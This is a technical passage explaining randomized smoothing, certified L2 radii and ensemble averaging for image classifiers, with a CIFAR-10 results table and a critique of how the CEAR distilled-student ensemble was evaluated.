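Let the smoothed classifier return the class that the original one gives most often when the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ. Suppose it answers "cat" on a share p of the noisy copies. Moving the image by δ moves the whole cloud of copies. The worst case is a flat boundary at right angles to δ, and the share then falls to

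Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂ / σ )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. "Cat" keeps its majority as long as the L2 length of δ is below the certified radius

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

At σ = 0.25, a share of 90% gives a radius of 0.32, and 99% gives 0.58. The proof does not depend on the attack or the gradients, so gradient masking cannot inflate the radius. The defender estimates the share p from a finite sample and uses a lower confidence bound, so the guarantee has a small chance of being wrong. More noise allows larger radii but lowers accuracy.

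Both *DENL* and Liang and Samavi adapt this theorem, but it guarantees little about their defences. It applies to the most frequent answer over many draws of noise, whereas their systems add noise once and return the resulting vote. If p is 90%, one answer in ten may be wrong even without an attack, and at the edge of the certified radius one in two may be wrong. The radius is also small. In 2021 Liang and Samavi used σ = 0.03 on CIFAR-10, with 10,000 noisy copies and 95% confidence. Even if all the copies agree, the lower bound on p is 99.97%, which gives a radius of 0.10, a fifth of the usual L2 budget.

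### Certifying an ensemble

Averaging several members can enlarge the radius because it makes the answer vary less with the noise. Suppose that the noise gives each member's margin for the right class a mean of μ and a standard deviation of s, and that the margins of any two members have correlation ρ. The average of K members has the same mean, but its variance is

s² · ( ρ + (1 − ρ)/K )

If the margins are roughly normal with mean μ and standard deviation s, one member classifies a fraction Φ(μ/s) of the noisy copies correctly and has a radius of σμ/s. Averaging K members whose margins have correlation ρ multiplies that radius by √( K / (1 + (K − 1)ρ) ), the same factor found earlier for members whose gradients have cosine ρ. With five members and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 1.29. If each member is right on 90% of the noisy copies, the ensemble is right on 95%, and at σ = 0.25 the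 radius grows from 0.32 to 0.41. If μ is negative, averaging makes the wrong answer more consistent.

Sadig, Maleki and colleagues (2026), in *CEAR*, tested this idea with distilled students. Teachers at temperatures from 2 to 6 supply soft labels, and five students learn to reproduce them on noisy images. In one version, the students train with varying amounts of noise, and each is weighted by its certified accuracy on separate images. Another version uses the same noise level throughout and combines the students' probabilities using their geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all five. This limits the influence of one badly wrong student.

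The table shows certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, which is the share of images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a certified L2 radius of at least the stated value. SWEEN is an earlier weighted ensemble of smoothed networks. The first three results columns use σ = 0.25, and the last two use σ = 1.

| Model | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 0.75 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
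| One network | 76% | 37% | 22% | 11% | 3% |
| SWEEN | 77% | 46% | 30% | 16% | 6% |
| Students, geometric median | 79% | 51% | 31% | 16% | 8% |
| Students, varied noise and weights | 76% | 49% | 36% | 20% | 10% |

At the usual L2 budget of 0.5, the best group of students had a certified accuracy 14 percentage points higher than a single network's and five points higher than SWEEN's. The pattern was similar on TinyImageNet, a harder set of small photographs, where certified accuracy at a radius of 0.3 with σ = 0.125 was 13% for one network, 18% for SWEEN and 26% for the students with varied noise. These gains are better evidence for a distilled ensemble than E-SMAD's gains, because they do not depend on the strength of an attack.

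The guarantees are still weak compared with the robustness measured under attack. In Dbouk and Shanbhag's 2022 experiments, an adversarially trained ResNet-20 kept 62% accuracy under PGD with a budget of 0.5. The students' certified accuracy at that budget was 51%. A better attack could lower the 62% figure but not the certified one. To cover the usual L∞ budget of 8/255 in full, an L2 guarantee needs a radius of about 1.74, and at 1.75 the best ensemble certified only 10% of the images.

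Sadig and colleagues also report that, at an L∞ budget of 0.03, attacks succeeded 46% of the time against their weighted ensemble and 97% of the time against the single network. But they attacked the single network directly, while for the ensemble they attacked one student at a time and tested the resulting images on the whole ensemble. The 46% therefore measures only how often attacks on one student transfer to the ensemble.

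Classifying 10,000 CIFAR-10 images took 33 seconds with one network, 162 with the weighted students and 171 with the geometric median, so running time grew in proportion to the number of members. Certification takes far more computation because every member has to process every noisy copy. With 10,000 copies, five students need 50,000 passes per image.

The five students are ResNet-110 networks, which are deep but narrow. Each has about 1.7 million parameters, so all five together are smaller than one ResNet-18. Sadig and colleagues compared them with a single network of the same architecture as one student. They did not test a smoothed network with five times the parameters, so their results support adding more small students but not replacing one large network with them.
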